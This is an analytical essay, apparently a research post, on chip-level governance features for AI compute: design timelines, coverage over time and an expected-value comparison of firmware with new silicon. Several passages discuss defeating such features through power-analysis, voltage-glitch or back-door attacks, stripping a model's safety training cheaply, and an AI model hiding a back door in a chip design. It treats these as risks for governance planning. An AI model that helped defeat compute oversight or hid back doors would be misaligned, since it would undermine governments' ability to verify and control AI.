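With D = 24 and R = 12, the wait is 36 months without AI. A fourfold speed-up (s = 4) cuts it to 18 months, since 24/4 + 12 = 18. The wait never falls below 12 months, however large s becomes. These values are illustrative, though an R of 12 months is close to the 13 months that OpenAI planned for Jalapeño.

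The table applies the formula to a project that begins in January 2027. The last column uses Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder, spread evenly as before.

| Speed-up of design (s) | Wait in months | First chips installed | Chance the automated coder has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | January 2030 | about 40% |
| 1.3 | 30 | July 2029 | about 50% |
| 2 | 24 | January 2029 | about 60% |
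| 4 | 18 | July 2028 | about 65% |
| 8 | 15 | April 2028 | about 70% |
| No limit | 12 | January 2028 | about 75% |

Most of the time saved comes from the first doubling of design speed, which saves a year, while going from four times to eight times the speed saves three months. On Alexander's flatter forecast, moving from the first row of the table to the last raises the chance that the features arrive in time by only about seven percentage points. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in November, the features would be too late even on the schedule in the last row.

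The formula's treatment of D is too optimistic. The fast case in the uncompressed schedule set out earlier has six months of specification, 12 of design and verification, and 11 from tape-out to shipment. AI can draft a specification, but it cannot settle what rival governments will let a chip do. If AI sped up only design and verification, making them four times as fast, the first shipment would move from June 2029 to September 2028, roughly when a crash programme without AI would finish.

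It may be slightly too pessimistic about R. Some of the time after tape-out goes to writing and fixing software for the new chip, which AI is good at. OpenAI got three models that were not in its original production plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. If AI halved the six months of testing in the fast case, R would fall from 11 months to eight.

A mistake can add more time than faster design saves. Raising s from 2 to 4 saves six months, while a fault that forces the factory to remake the chip can add eight. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set of masks for the most advanced process costs over $30 million, so chipmakers have good reason to verify slowly. AI that catches one more serious bug before tape-out could therefore be more useful than AI that writes code twice as fast. Jalapeño's first version worked, but by August 2026 OpenAI already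 had a second version in the factory, with about 25% more performance per watt.

A shorter design stage would also help get a feature into chips already planned. With yearly launches, cutting the wait from three years to 18 months would leave a chipmaker with one or two generations in development at once instead of three, so a new requirement would come too late for fewer of them. Ho doubts that OpenAI will do such fast projects back to back, because the underlying technology does not improve quickly enough to justify replacing a fleet. That limits how often new chips appear, but a chipmaker could still start designing each one later and keep its specification open for longer.

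### Why a governance feature is an unusual design task

A governance feature can be far smaller than the chip it sits on. Each security block in Petrie's off-switch design needs about 10,000 logic gates, most of them for checking signatures. AI agents can already design circuits of that size. Li and colleagues' agents laid out an encryption circuit with about 15,500 cells. Krishna and colleagues, at the start-up Verkor, report that their system designed another encryption circuit from a short written request in about two days, using a component library for a 7-nanometre process. They report that the circuit's speed compared well with that of commercial products. AI could probably design a security block now, although no factory has made Verkor's circuit and the report is the company's own.

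Fitting thousands of blocks into a processor is harder. Petrie wants each block to control an essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. He suggests putting the blocks where signals arrive with time to spare, so that they don't slow the chip. Somebody then has to check that every route data can take passes through several blocks, because an attacker would look for a route that doesn't.

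Verkor tried a similar job when it had its system add a function to an existing network switch. The function summed data from several machines as the data passed through. The work took about four hours, but the engineers had to write much more detailed instructions than for new designs. An AI chip is much larger, and only its maker has the design files.

AI could make the blocks safer by reducing the work of designing different versions. Petrie recommends putting several kinds in each chip, with different cryptography and layouts, so that one flaw would not compromise all of them, but each variant is more work for human engineers. Verkor's system produced two very different versions of its encryption circuit, one for a reprogrammable chip and one for a custom chip. The system's developers say that restructuring such a design would be laborious and error-prone for people.

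Checking the blocks against attackers is much harder to automate, because no reference lists every trick an attacker might try. AI has done best in chip design where a program can score each attempt. Nvidia's cell designer has a rule checker, and Verkor's system compared its encryption circuit with a trusted reference on about 100,000 random inputs. That comparison showed that the circuit encrypted correctly, but it could not show whether the circuit would reveal its key through its power consumption or skip a check if somebody hit it with a laser at the right moment.

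AI could search for many of these weaknesses in simulation before tape-out, and would probably find some that people miss. But the most convincing test is still an attack on a finished chip, so security testing adds to R, the part of the wait that faster design doesn't shorten. If attackers found a serious flaw in the block itself, the chipmaker would need another production run.

Building trust between states also takes time. Petrie proposes auditing the finished design, then taking apart a sample of manufactured chips and photographing their circuits to check that nobody altered them. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck even in ordinary projects. A review by a rival's inspectors would be slower, especially if they suspected the American AI model that wrote the design of hiding a back door in it. Dally describes some of the arithmetic circuits that Nvidia's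 AI produces as "bizarre", although they are 20–30% better than human ones. Such designs are fine for an adder, but for a circuit that Chinese and American inspectors both have to understand, a plain design that takes longer is probably the better choice.

An AI system that optimises a chip for speed might also remove features that governance needs. In OpenAI's tests on small open-source processors, models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI thinks part of the reason may be that the models could leave out features that did little for speed, such as performance counters. The cheapest kind of compute metering starts with such counters, so a government that wanted a meter would have to include it in the design requirements.

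### Faster design against faster AI

Faster design could arrive too late to help. An AI that could design a whole processor by itself would be close to one that could automate AI research, and the arrival of automated research is the most useful deadline for planning. If both capabilities arrived together, the first AI-designed chips would reach data centres about R months after the deadline, whatever its date, even though the chips were supposed to be in place before it.

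This is a strong objection to waiting for better AI, but it does not apply to using the AI help that already exists. OpenAI found o3-mini, a far weaker model than today's, useful on Jalapeño in early 2025. With D = 24 and R = 12, a project that started now with a twofold speed-up would take 24 months. Waiting for a fourfold speed-up would finish the project sooner only if the speed-up arrived within six months, and waiting for instant design would do so only if it arrived within a year.

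A project can start now and change tools along the way. Suppose design goes twice as fast for six months and four times as fast afterwards. Half the design work is done when the better tools arrive, the rest takes three months, and the chips are ready after 21 months. A project that waited six months for the better tools would need 24 months.

AI will help other chip designers too. OpenAI had no chip business a few years ago, and its first chip, Jalapeño, beat Nvidia's Blackwell on performance per watt in almost all the tests that Shan and colleagues describe, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. According to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, Anthropic is considering its own chip. With more designers, more companies would have to adopt a governance feature, and a rule that applied only to chips for sale would not cover Jalapeño, which only OpenAI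 will use.

This is a manageable problem in the United States. Meta, Amazon and Google get design help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell. If those two offered a security block as a standard part, it could end up in several companies' chips. New entrants also need more than a fast design. Shan and colleagues note that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have struggled despite starting much earlier.

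China is a different case because Washington cannot require anything of Huawei. Until about 2030, however, Huawei will be held back by a lack of high-bandwidth memory and of access to the most advanced lithography machines, which AI design tools cannot supply. Faster design could improve each Huawei chip without letting the company make many more. Once China can manufacture advanced chips in quantity, good AI design tools would help it catch up sooner, which would shorten the period in which a few allied governments can decide what goes into the world's best chips.

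## What compute controls can do after transformative AI arrives

A chip governance feature could still be useful if it becomes widespread only after transformative AI arrives, contrary to the "too late" argument. A group needs chips to run a trained model as well as to train it, so the number of AI workers it commands depends on its stock of chips. A late feature could limit that number, or let rival states check each other's numbers. How much this would matter depends on how far AI can improve using the chips that already exist, and on how long the transition takes.

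### How many AI workers a chip can run

Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could have run with GPT-5, its leading model in late 2025. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Epoch AI put their output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the speed of the chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends. It then divided that output by the number of tokens in one person's working day, which it estimated in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. On software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for eight hours of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

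Combining the two gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. A copy running day and night at human speed does three working days every 24 hours, so 7 million workers equal the output of about 2.3 million copies running at once, or roughly five per H100-equivalent. The 90% interval is about 0.3 to 200 copies per chip. These figures count only tasks that AI can do, and GPT-5 could not do most jobs from start to finish.

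*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a higher number for a more advanced model. Dean expected the leading AI company to be running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute, or around a million H100-equivalents. That would be some 50 human-speed copies per H100-equivalent. He assumed much better algorithms and chips specialised for running models.

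Dean also expected the company to use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% to generate training data. Even a company with a million superintelligent researchers would therefore have to ration chips. Chips are already scarce for some uses. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year. The demand figure is shaky because it comes from token counts that mix large and small models. But AI that could do a researcher's job would surely increase demand, so chips are likely to be a tighter limit after transformative AI arrives than before.

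### A country before and after governed chips become the majority

The country in the earlier example has 2 million H100-equivalents when the first chips with a governance feature ship. Every chip it adds afterwards has the feature, and its total stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose it uses all its chips to run AI workers, with each chip running five copies at human speed. In practice it would keep many chips for research, but it could switch those to running workers if it wanted to cheat.

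| Time after first shipment | Workers on old chips | Workers on governed chips | Governed share | Workers on old chips if software triples output each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 0 | 0% | 10 million |
| 6 months | 10 million | 6 million | 37% | 17 million |
| 1 year | 10 million | 15 million | 60% | 30 million |
| 2 years | 10 million | 53 million | 84% | 90 million |
| 3 years | 10 million | 146 million | 94% | 270 million |

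Governed chips become the majority after about nine months. Before then, a regulator who withdrew every licence would stop fewer than half of the country's AI workers. After three years, doing so would stop 94% of them, leaving the 10 million the country started with.

If a treaty capped the country at 50 million AI workers and software did not improve, the country would pass the cap after about 21 months without the feature. With the feature, licences could keep the country under the cap indefinitely, because the old chips can run only 10 million AI workers.

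If better software tripled the number of workers per chip every year, the country would pass the cap after about ten months without the feature and about 18 months with it. The late feature would therefore gain about eight months. By month 18, the old chips alone could run 50 million workers, even with every governed chip switched off. At Dean's 50 copies per chip, the old chips could run 100 million workers, and the cap would fail on the first day.

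A limit on chips in use would last longer than a limit on AI workers, since better software can increase the number of workers each chip runs but not the number of chips. A chip limit would suit two states that care mainly about the balance between them. If both had similar models and one had ten times as many chips, it would have about ten times as many workers, even as software improved.

### Whether software alone could settle matters

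Automated researchers might improve AI enormously without any new chips. If they did so within months, the outcome might be decided before a late governance feature covered any chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The usual objection is that research needs experiments, which need compute, so millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon be waiting to run their experiments.

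Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this reply into a standard economic formula:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. Both are set to 1 today. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, research speed cannot exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour is available.

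| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute | Time needed for a year of today's progress |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 6 months |
| −0.4 | about 6 times | 2 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 11 days |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 9 hours |
| 0 | no limit | no minimum |

Economists' estimates of the substitution parameter between labour and capital in the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would rule out the most extreme speeds of AI progress. Forethought expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Factories cannot easily replace machines with cleverer workers, but AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design better ones and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher matched the best at their company, and their median guess was six times.

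Sceptics answer that experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs to be informative, and that better algorithms do not reduce the compute these experiments need relative to those runs. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a good reply, but the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years, which may have hidden a bottleneck.

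Data from AI companies do not settle whether compute and labour can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two can replace each other. The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying for experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

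Both results rest on 27 data points and on the assumption that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would be nine times as much as final training runs. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but the estimates are too far apart for anyone to be confident that it did.

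Cunningham and colleagues ask a more limited question: is the feedback already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff? They multiply three effects:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The estimate based on engineers' reports is about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

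They published this in September 2026, before METR's November findings. At 15% a point, research productivity would double every five points. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about eight points between August 2025 and April 2026, or one a month, so productivity would have to double roughly every five months. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling within a few months, which is close to that rate. But their ratings describe people's output, and the number of experiments they can run does not double with it.

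Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, the total compute needed would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations growth spurts. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at algorithms research but not at most other work. In either case, a feature that missed the arrival of automated research could still be useful. But in a summary for METR (2026), two of the nine economists wrote that the evidence for such limits is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

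Forethought put the chance at 10–40% that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. If that growth is taken literally, one chip could then do a training run that used to need 100,000, and no level of coverage could stop anyone from training a given model. If such a year began at the end of 2027, it would end about two months after a successful crash programme shipped its first chips.

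If compute is a bottleneck, a late feature that limited new chips would limit research as well as the number of workers. The maximum speed in the formula is proportional to K, so among countries with plenty of AI researchers, one with ten times the compute could progress up to ten times as fast.

### Copied models and defeated protections

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on a chip that has no governance feature. Gomes notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools run compressed versions on consumer computers. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. Gomes cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

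This objection is decisive for harms that need only a few copies of a model, such as advice on making a weapon. It is much weaker for anything that needs many copies. A laptop can run a small model, but running 10 million copies of a frontier model would take about 2 million chips at Epoch AI's median estimate, which somebody would have to buy, house and power. Gomes himself concludes that governments should put safeguards in the hardware, because restricting models would push users towards computers that nobody monitors. One of his examples is a limit on how much computation a chip will do for work it cannot attest. He recognises that older hardware makes the transition difficult.

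AI might also help chip owners break the governance feature. A company with millions of AI workers could put more effort into finding a flaw than most states can today. The most dangerous flaw would be one that an owner could exploit through software, because a single discovery could disable the feature on every chip with the same design.

Defenders would have AI too, so a feature designed after AI automates research might be stronger than one rushed out beforehand. But defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Nobody can say yet which side AI will help more. Until that is clearer, a treaty that depends on late features should also have inspectors and cameras, which would still work if somebody broke a chip's code.

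### What happens to chip production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by the feedback loops that drive them. In the classic kind, AI improves AI software. In the others, AI also helps to design better chips and eventually to build more of them. These extra loops would probably be slower, since even an excellent chip design has to be manufactured.

Growth in AI chip production may slow around the time transformative AI arrives. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production capacity in 2023 and might use up to 40% by 2027. Until then, AI chip production can grow by taking capacity from phones and other products. After that, it will need new factories, and Dean expected its annual growth to fall from 65% to about 25%. Chips also become about 35% more efficient each year, so the compute produced would still grow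 about 1.7-fold annually. If the world's stock of compute grew at that pace, a new feature would cover about 40% of it after one year and 80% after three, compared with 60% and 94% at the recent growth rate.

Revenue from AI could pay for much faster expansion of compute. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. They expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but AI companies already use their growing revenue to buy chips. If robots eventually built factories and the world's stock of compute grew tenfold in a year, a governance feature present in every new chip would cover 90% of the stock by the end of that year, which is faster than any plan for replacing chips could achieve.

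Very capable AI might also help a country build advanced chips outside the controlled supply chain. It would have to help with manufacturing as well as design, because Huawei is short of memory and lithography machines. If it did so in China, China's supply of chips without the governance feature would grow quickly.

### How long the transition lasts

The arrival of transformative AI may be spread over years, so a chip governance feature that isn't ready at the start could still be used later in the transition. In her Planned Obsolescence post on fast and slow transitions, Cotra measures speed by the pace of progress in physical technology. She imagines that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make in each calendar year.

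On the fast view, physical technology changes little at first, and then AI produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, physical changes appear before AI can do all of science, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about extreme risks expect neither, because they think automating science would speed up progress only modestly.

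Politics could lengthen any of these. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation might substantially slow the use of AI even after the technical conditions for acceleration exist. Cotra thinks slowing down would be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. Rival governments might agree to slow down, but each would want to know that the other had done so too.

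O'Gara and colleagues describe the problem as a security dilemma, in which both sides race ahead because each suspects the other of secretly breaking a limit, even if both would prefer to stop. Evidence of compliance could remove the reason to race. It would matter most when AI workers were about to determine which side had the stronger military, which is probably after automated research arrives.

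The same stakes would make cheating more tempting. A government with a clear lead might also see little reason to accept limits, particularly if it expected to be far ahead within months. The best time for an agreement may be when neither side is sure who will win, and that period could be short. Governments could not expect to use a feature they only started designing then, so O'Gara and colleagues see the purpose of technical research now as giving governments tools they can later choose whether to use.

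### When a late feature keeps its value

If AI transforms the world slowly, a chip governance feature that arrives late keeps most of its value. Suppose automated research arrives in 2028 and a feature first ships in mid-2029. At recent growth rates, chips with the feature would make up more than half of the world's compute by the second half of 2030, while AI was still limited by the need to build factories and power plants. Governments could use the feature to limit the largest AI workforces and to verify agreements about them. They would still need inspections for older chips without the feature, and small groups could still run dangerous models in secret.

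If AI advances quickly using only existing chips, a governance feature that arrives late loses nearly all its value. The group that led at the start would have secured its lead, and perhaps weapons nobody else could match, before governed chips were common. Only firmware, retrofits and inspections could matter in time. Forethought's 10–40% is the closest thing to a published probability for this scenario, but it dates from 2025 and covers only very large gains within a year. The November findings are a reason to take the upper part of that range more seriously.

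If progress is fast and new chip factories are built, the value of a governance feature depends on whether it is ready before the factories start up. If it is, and governments can regulate the companies that own the factories, nearly all of the world's compute could have the feature within a year or two. If the feature is late, the stock of chips without it would be many times larger by the time a new design was ready. A chipmaker that already had a finished and tested design could include the feature in the first chips from those factories, even if it had never sold a chip with it.

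## The expected value of chip governance across possible arrival dates

Governments have to decide which chip governance features to fund before anyone knows when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve afterwards. They can estimate how much good each feature would do at each plausible arrival date, then weight those estimates by how likely the dates are. With illustrative numbers, new silicon usually has a higher expected value than firmware, even for people who expect AI fairly soon. Firmware is the better choice mainly if AI arrives in the roughly two years after the firmware is ready but before new chips have spread.

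### The model

The value of a feature is:

value = sum over dates t of [p(t) × I(t) × s × c(t)] − cost

Here p(t) is the probability that AI able to automate AI research arrives at date t, and c(t) is coverage at that date. Importance, I(t), is how much good perfect control over chips would do if such AI arrived at t, compared with other dates. Strength, s, is the share of that good, from 0 to 1, that the feature achieves on the chips that have it. If importance is 1 at every date, the score before costs is the fraction of the benefit of perfect control that a government can expect to get.

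A feature's strength depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting mostly attack through software, and signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can buy tools that read a key from a chip's power use or corrupt a licence check with a voltage glitch, and Ansari doubts that Petrie's tiny security blocks have room for defences against these attacks. States can take chips apart in specialised laboratories, but Ansari worries more that they could slip a back door into the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run at once. The same firmware might therefore have a strength of 0.6 against a cloud company, 0.3 against a smuggling ring and 0.05 against a state. These numbers are guesses, but their order isn't controversial.

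Tests can also make a feature look stronger than it is. Ansari cites software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

The model assumes the benefit is proportional to coverage. This is about right for export controls, because each extra chip covered makes smuggling a little harder. A commenter on *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* compares this to sanctions on Russian oil, which leak a lot but still left Russia selling at $15–20 a barrel below the benchmark price in 2024 and 2025. The assumption is badly wrong for a strict treaty, because 60% coverage may be no better than none.

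### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI arrives at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2035, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Firmware has a strength of 0.3 and covers 60% of compute at all three dates. New silicon has a strength of 0.9 and first ships in January 2030, about half a year later than the fast case for an ordinary project started in January 2027. It covers no compute at the end of 2028, 60% by the end of 2030 if compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, and nearly all compute by the end of 2035.

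If control is equally important at every date, the scores are:

- Firmware: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- New silicon: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.34

Silicon scores almost twice as high as firmware, even though it has a 50% chance of arriving too late to be useful. If it arrives in time, it is three times as strong as firmware and eventually covers more chips.

Suppose control matters more if AI arrives early, because the world will be less prepared, and importance is 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three dates. Firmware rises to 0.18 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.25, and silicon falls to 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.25, so the two tie exactly. If silicon then slips by two years, to January 2032, it also misses the 2030 arrival and scores about 0.09.

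The table repeats the calculation for someone with slower timelines, who puts 5% on 2028, 15% on 2030 and 80% on 2035. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the importance weights change the scale.

| Feature | 50/30/20, equal importance | 50/30/20, importance 2, 1, 0.5 | 5/15/80, equal importance | 5/15/80, importance 2, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
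| New silicon from January 2030 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| New silicon from January 2032 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With the slower distribution, silicon wins easily on either set of weights, and it still wins if it ships two years late.

### Which inputs decide the result

In this example, silicon overtakes firmware about six months after the new chips ship. Firmware's strength times its coverage is 0.18, and silicon reaches that when it covers 20% of compute. At recent growth rates, reaching 20% takes about three months, plus about three more for companies to install the chips. Firmware is therefore the better feature only if AI arrives between the date the firmware is ready and roughly the middle of 2030.

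The result depends most on the chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If all three arrival dates are weighted equally, and the remaining probability is still split 60/40 between 2030 and 2035, silicon stays ahead until that chance passes about 74%. With the importance weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 50%.

The shipping date matters nearly as much, although the example exaggerates its effect by allowing only three arrival dates. A chip that ships in January 2031 misses the 2030 arrival, while one that ships a year earlier gets 60% coverage. Real forecasts are smoother. With equal importance, and with the dates Halstead gave in August spread evenly as before, silicon scores about 0.32 if it ships in January 2030 and 0.25 if it ships two years later. On Scott Alexander's figures, it scores 0.58 and 0.51. A two-year delay therefore lowers silicon's value by about a fifth on the faster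 forecast and a tenth on the slower one, rather than by half or more. Firmware that is ready in January 2028 scores about 0.14 on both forecasts. Both forecasts predate METR's November report, so they probably overstate silicon's value.

Delay also matters for firmware, which is quick to write but has little value on short timelines unless politicians act quickly. If Congress took until August 2029 to require an operating licence, as it might, the firmware would miss the 2028 arrival in the example. Its score with the 2, 1 and 0.5 weights would fall from 0.25 to 0.07, a slightly bigger loss than a two-year delay causes for silicon.

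How fast companies buy new chips matters less. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, silicon's score with equal importance would drop from 0.34 to 0.25, still higher than firmware's.

The financial cost matters even less. If a feature added 1% to companies' spending on AI chips and data centres from 2030 through 2035, it would cost $60 billion at the 2026 spending level of roughly $1 trillion a year. A feature scoring 0.34 would justify that cost if perfect control were worth more than about $175 billion, which is under 0.2% of one year's world output. Anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe would value control far above that.

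The harm from misuse is harder to estimate. Ansari repeats a warning that a corrupt or oppressive government could abuse tools such as chip registries, and that central control over compute could entrench dominant companies. He also thinks a governance mechanism that fails when companies deploy it could create false security and delay something better, which would make its strength effectively negative. The model can include these harms only if someone estimates their size, and the estimates would be mostly guesswork.

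### Whether control matters more if AI comes early

Firmware and silicon tie only if control is four times as important in 2028 as in 2035. Many people who work on AI risk believe something similar about their own work. They argue that few people are preparing for an early arrival, so each extra person makes more difference, and that the risk of AI taking over is higher when there is less time to prepare.

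Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts both points but argues that they leave out too much. It defines leverage as how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date, and compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date would give people who worry about AI more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. The note estimates that one such community, effective altruism, has grown by 10–25% a year. If the date is later, AI will probably also improve more slowly once it automates research, which would give institutions more warning and perhaps years in which they can hire human-level AI to help.

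They also argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more when the future would otherwise go well. If AI arrives in 2027, a small group might seize extreme power. If it arrives in 2045, China is more likely to lead, which they think makes a free and open future less likely. They estimated the value of a future without AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities. For 2027, one researcher estimated a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, 97% of avoiding other catastrophes, 57% that people with good enough values hold power, and 50% that society then avoids serious mistakes in working out and acting on those values. The resulting value is 0.21.

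| Date of automated AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| End of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| End of 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two differ about fivefold on how good the future is likely to be for 2027, but both put 2035 on top. On their numbers, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. (The first researcher's own probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, so 2035's lead over 2045 is nearer 75% than the published 93%.)

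Forethought doesn't put much weight on these figures. The first researcher calls several inputs "illegible guesses", and the second is especially unsure of one estimate. They add that making the estimates on a different day could have put the short timeline ahead. Their main claim is only that the value of the future belongs in the calculation. This seems right, and that value is easy to add to the chip example. If importance falls from 2 to 0.5 because of takeover risk alone, and the value of the future rises steadily by 29–54% between 2027 and 2035, silicon goes from an exact tie to a lead of roughly 10–17%, a small change compared with the effect of a two-year slip.

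For reducing takeover risk, Forethought favours focusing on timelines of two to ten years. It suggests the shorter end for people who can start work immediately and the longer end for funders, because money is hard to spend well quickly. For improving a future in which AI does not take over, it favours timelines of ten years or more. Chip governance could serve either goal, since it could verify a pause or stop one group from gathering all the compute. An engineer who already knows Nvidia's firmware should probably work on what can be ready by 2028. A funder with $50 million is better placed to pay for enclosures and attacks on prototypes, which take years whatever the budget.

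Chip governance is also a special case because its importance depends on how much new chips affect the outcome. If AI arrives in 2027 and improves through software alone, the chips already installed may be enough, and controlling new ones would do little. Forethought expects later transitions to rely more on making chips, which would make chip controls more important in the 2030s. Their importance would eventually fall again, because China may produce advanced chips in quantity and better algorithms will let smaller clusters do more. With importance of 1, 2 and 1 for 2028, 2030 and 2035, silicon would score 0.50 and firmware 0.23. This rise and fall seems at least as plausible for chip controls as a steady decline, which is a reason to doubt the tie.

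### Which work carries over

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should spread their probability over a wide range of arrival dates and take slow projects seriously. His own median for transformative AI is 2038. His example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to a new chip feature, but the odds are worse because in the slow case it takes more than five years to spread.

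Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, reports that Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but wants a balanced portfolio. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a page about the same July interview, Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, though he finds a rapid intelligence explosion credible.

A commenter replied to Ord's essay that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. His most useful argument for chip governance was that he expected work aimed at short timelines to carry over well and do little harm if AI took longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines tends to help less if AI comes soon.

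Chip governance measures built for an early arrival date would mostly stay useful if AI arrived later. Petrie's operating licences could carry over to later hardware. Landmark servers that locate today's chips could locate later ones, and a record of who owns each chip stays useful for as long as the chip runs. Officials would also learn which alarms are false. But a chip design that is still unfinished in 2028 cannot help if AI arrives that year.

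Another commenter doubted that such work is harmless, saying that some AI companies have justified racing to the frontier by arguing that powerful AI was coming soon and that they should be the ones to build it safely. Chip governance has a milder version of this problem. A hurried firmware rule could become the permanent standard because companies have already paid to comply with it, and a badly run system could make governments distrust chip governance altogether. Early work also fails to carry over if the world changes too much. Software written for Nvidia's chips will be less useful if Google's or Huawei's chips do most AI computing by 2035.

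Work on new silicon also has some benefit for existing hardware. Researchers who attack prototypes find flaws in today's chips, and an enclosure developed for a new chip might also fit around an old server. The commenter's point is a good reason to write firmware first and make it compatible with later hardware, but a weaker reason to postpone the hardware.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats features as alternatives, but a government could use both firmware and new silicon because they work on different chips. Suppose it does, and firmware reaches 60% of the chips that lack the new feature. At the end of 2028 the pair scores 0.18, all from firmware. At the end of 2030 the new chips contribute 0.54 and firmware on the old ones adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.07, for a total of 0.61. By 2035 firmware adds almost nothing to silicon's 0.9. Weighted by the 50/30/20 probabilities, the pair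 scores 0.45, with or without the importance weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. Where firmware and silicon tie at 0.25, using both is 1.8 times as valuable as using either one. Settling the argument about importance is also much less urgent, since using both is the best plan with or without those weights.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* suggests that if AI arrives very soon, global cooperation to prevent loss of control matters most, and that fights over hardware make this cooperation harder. If that is right, an American tracking rule could make a treaty less likely, and it would be worth less than its score. But the rule might also help a treaty by producing records of where chips are, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

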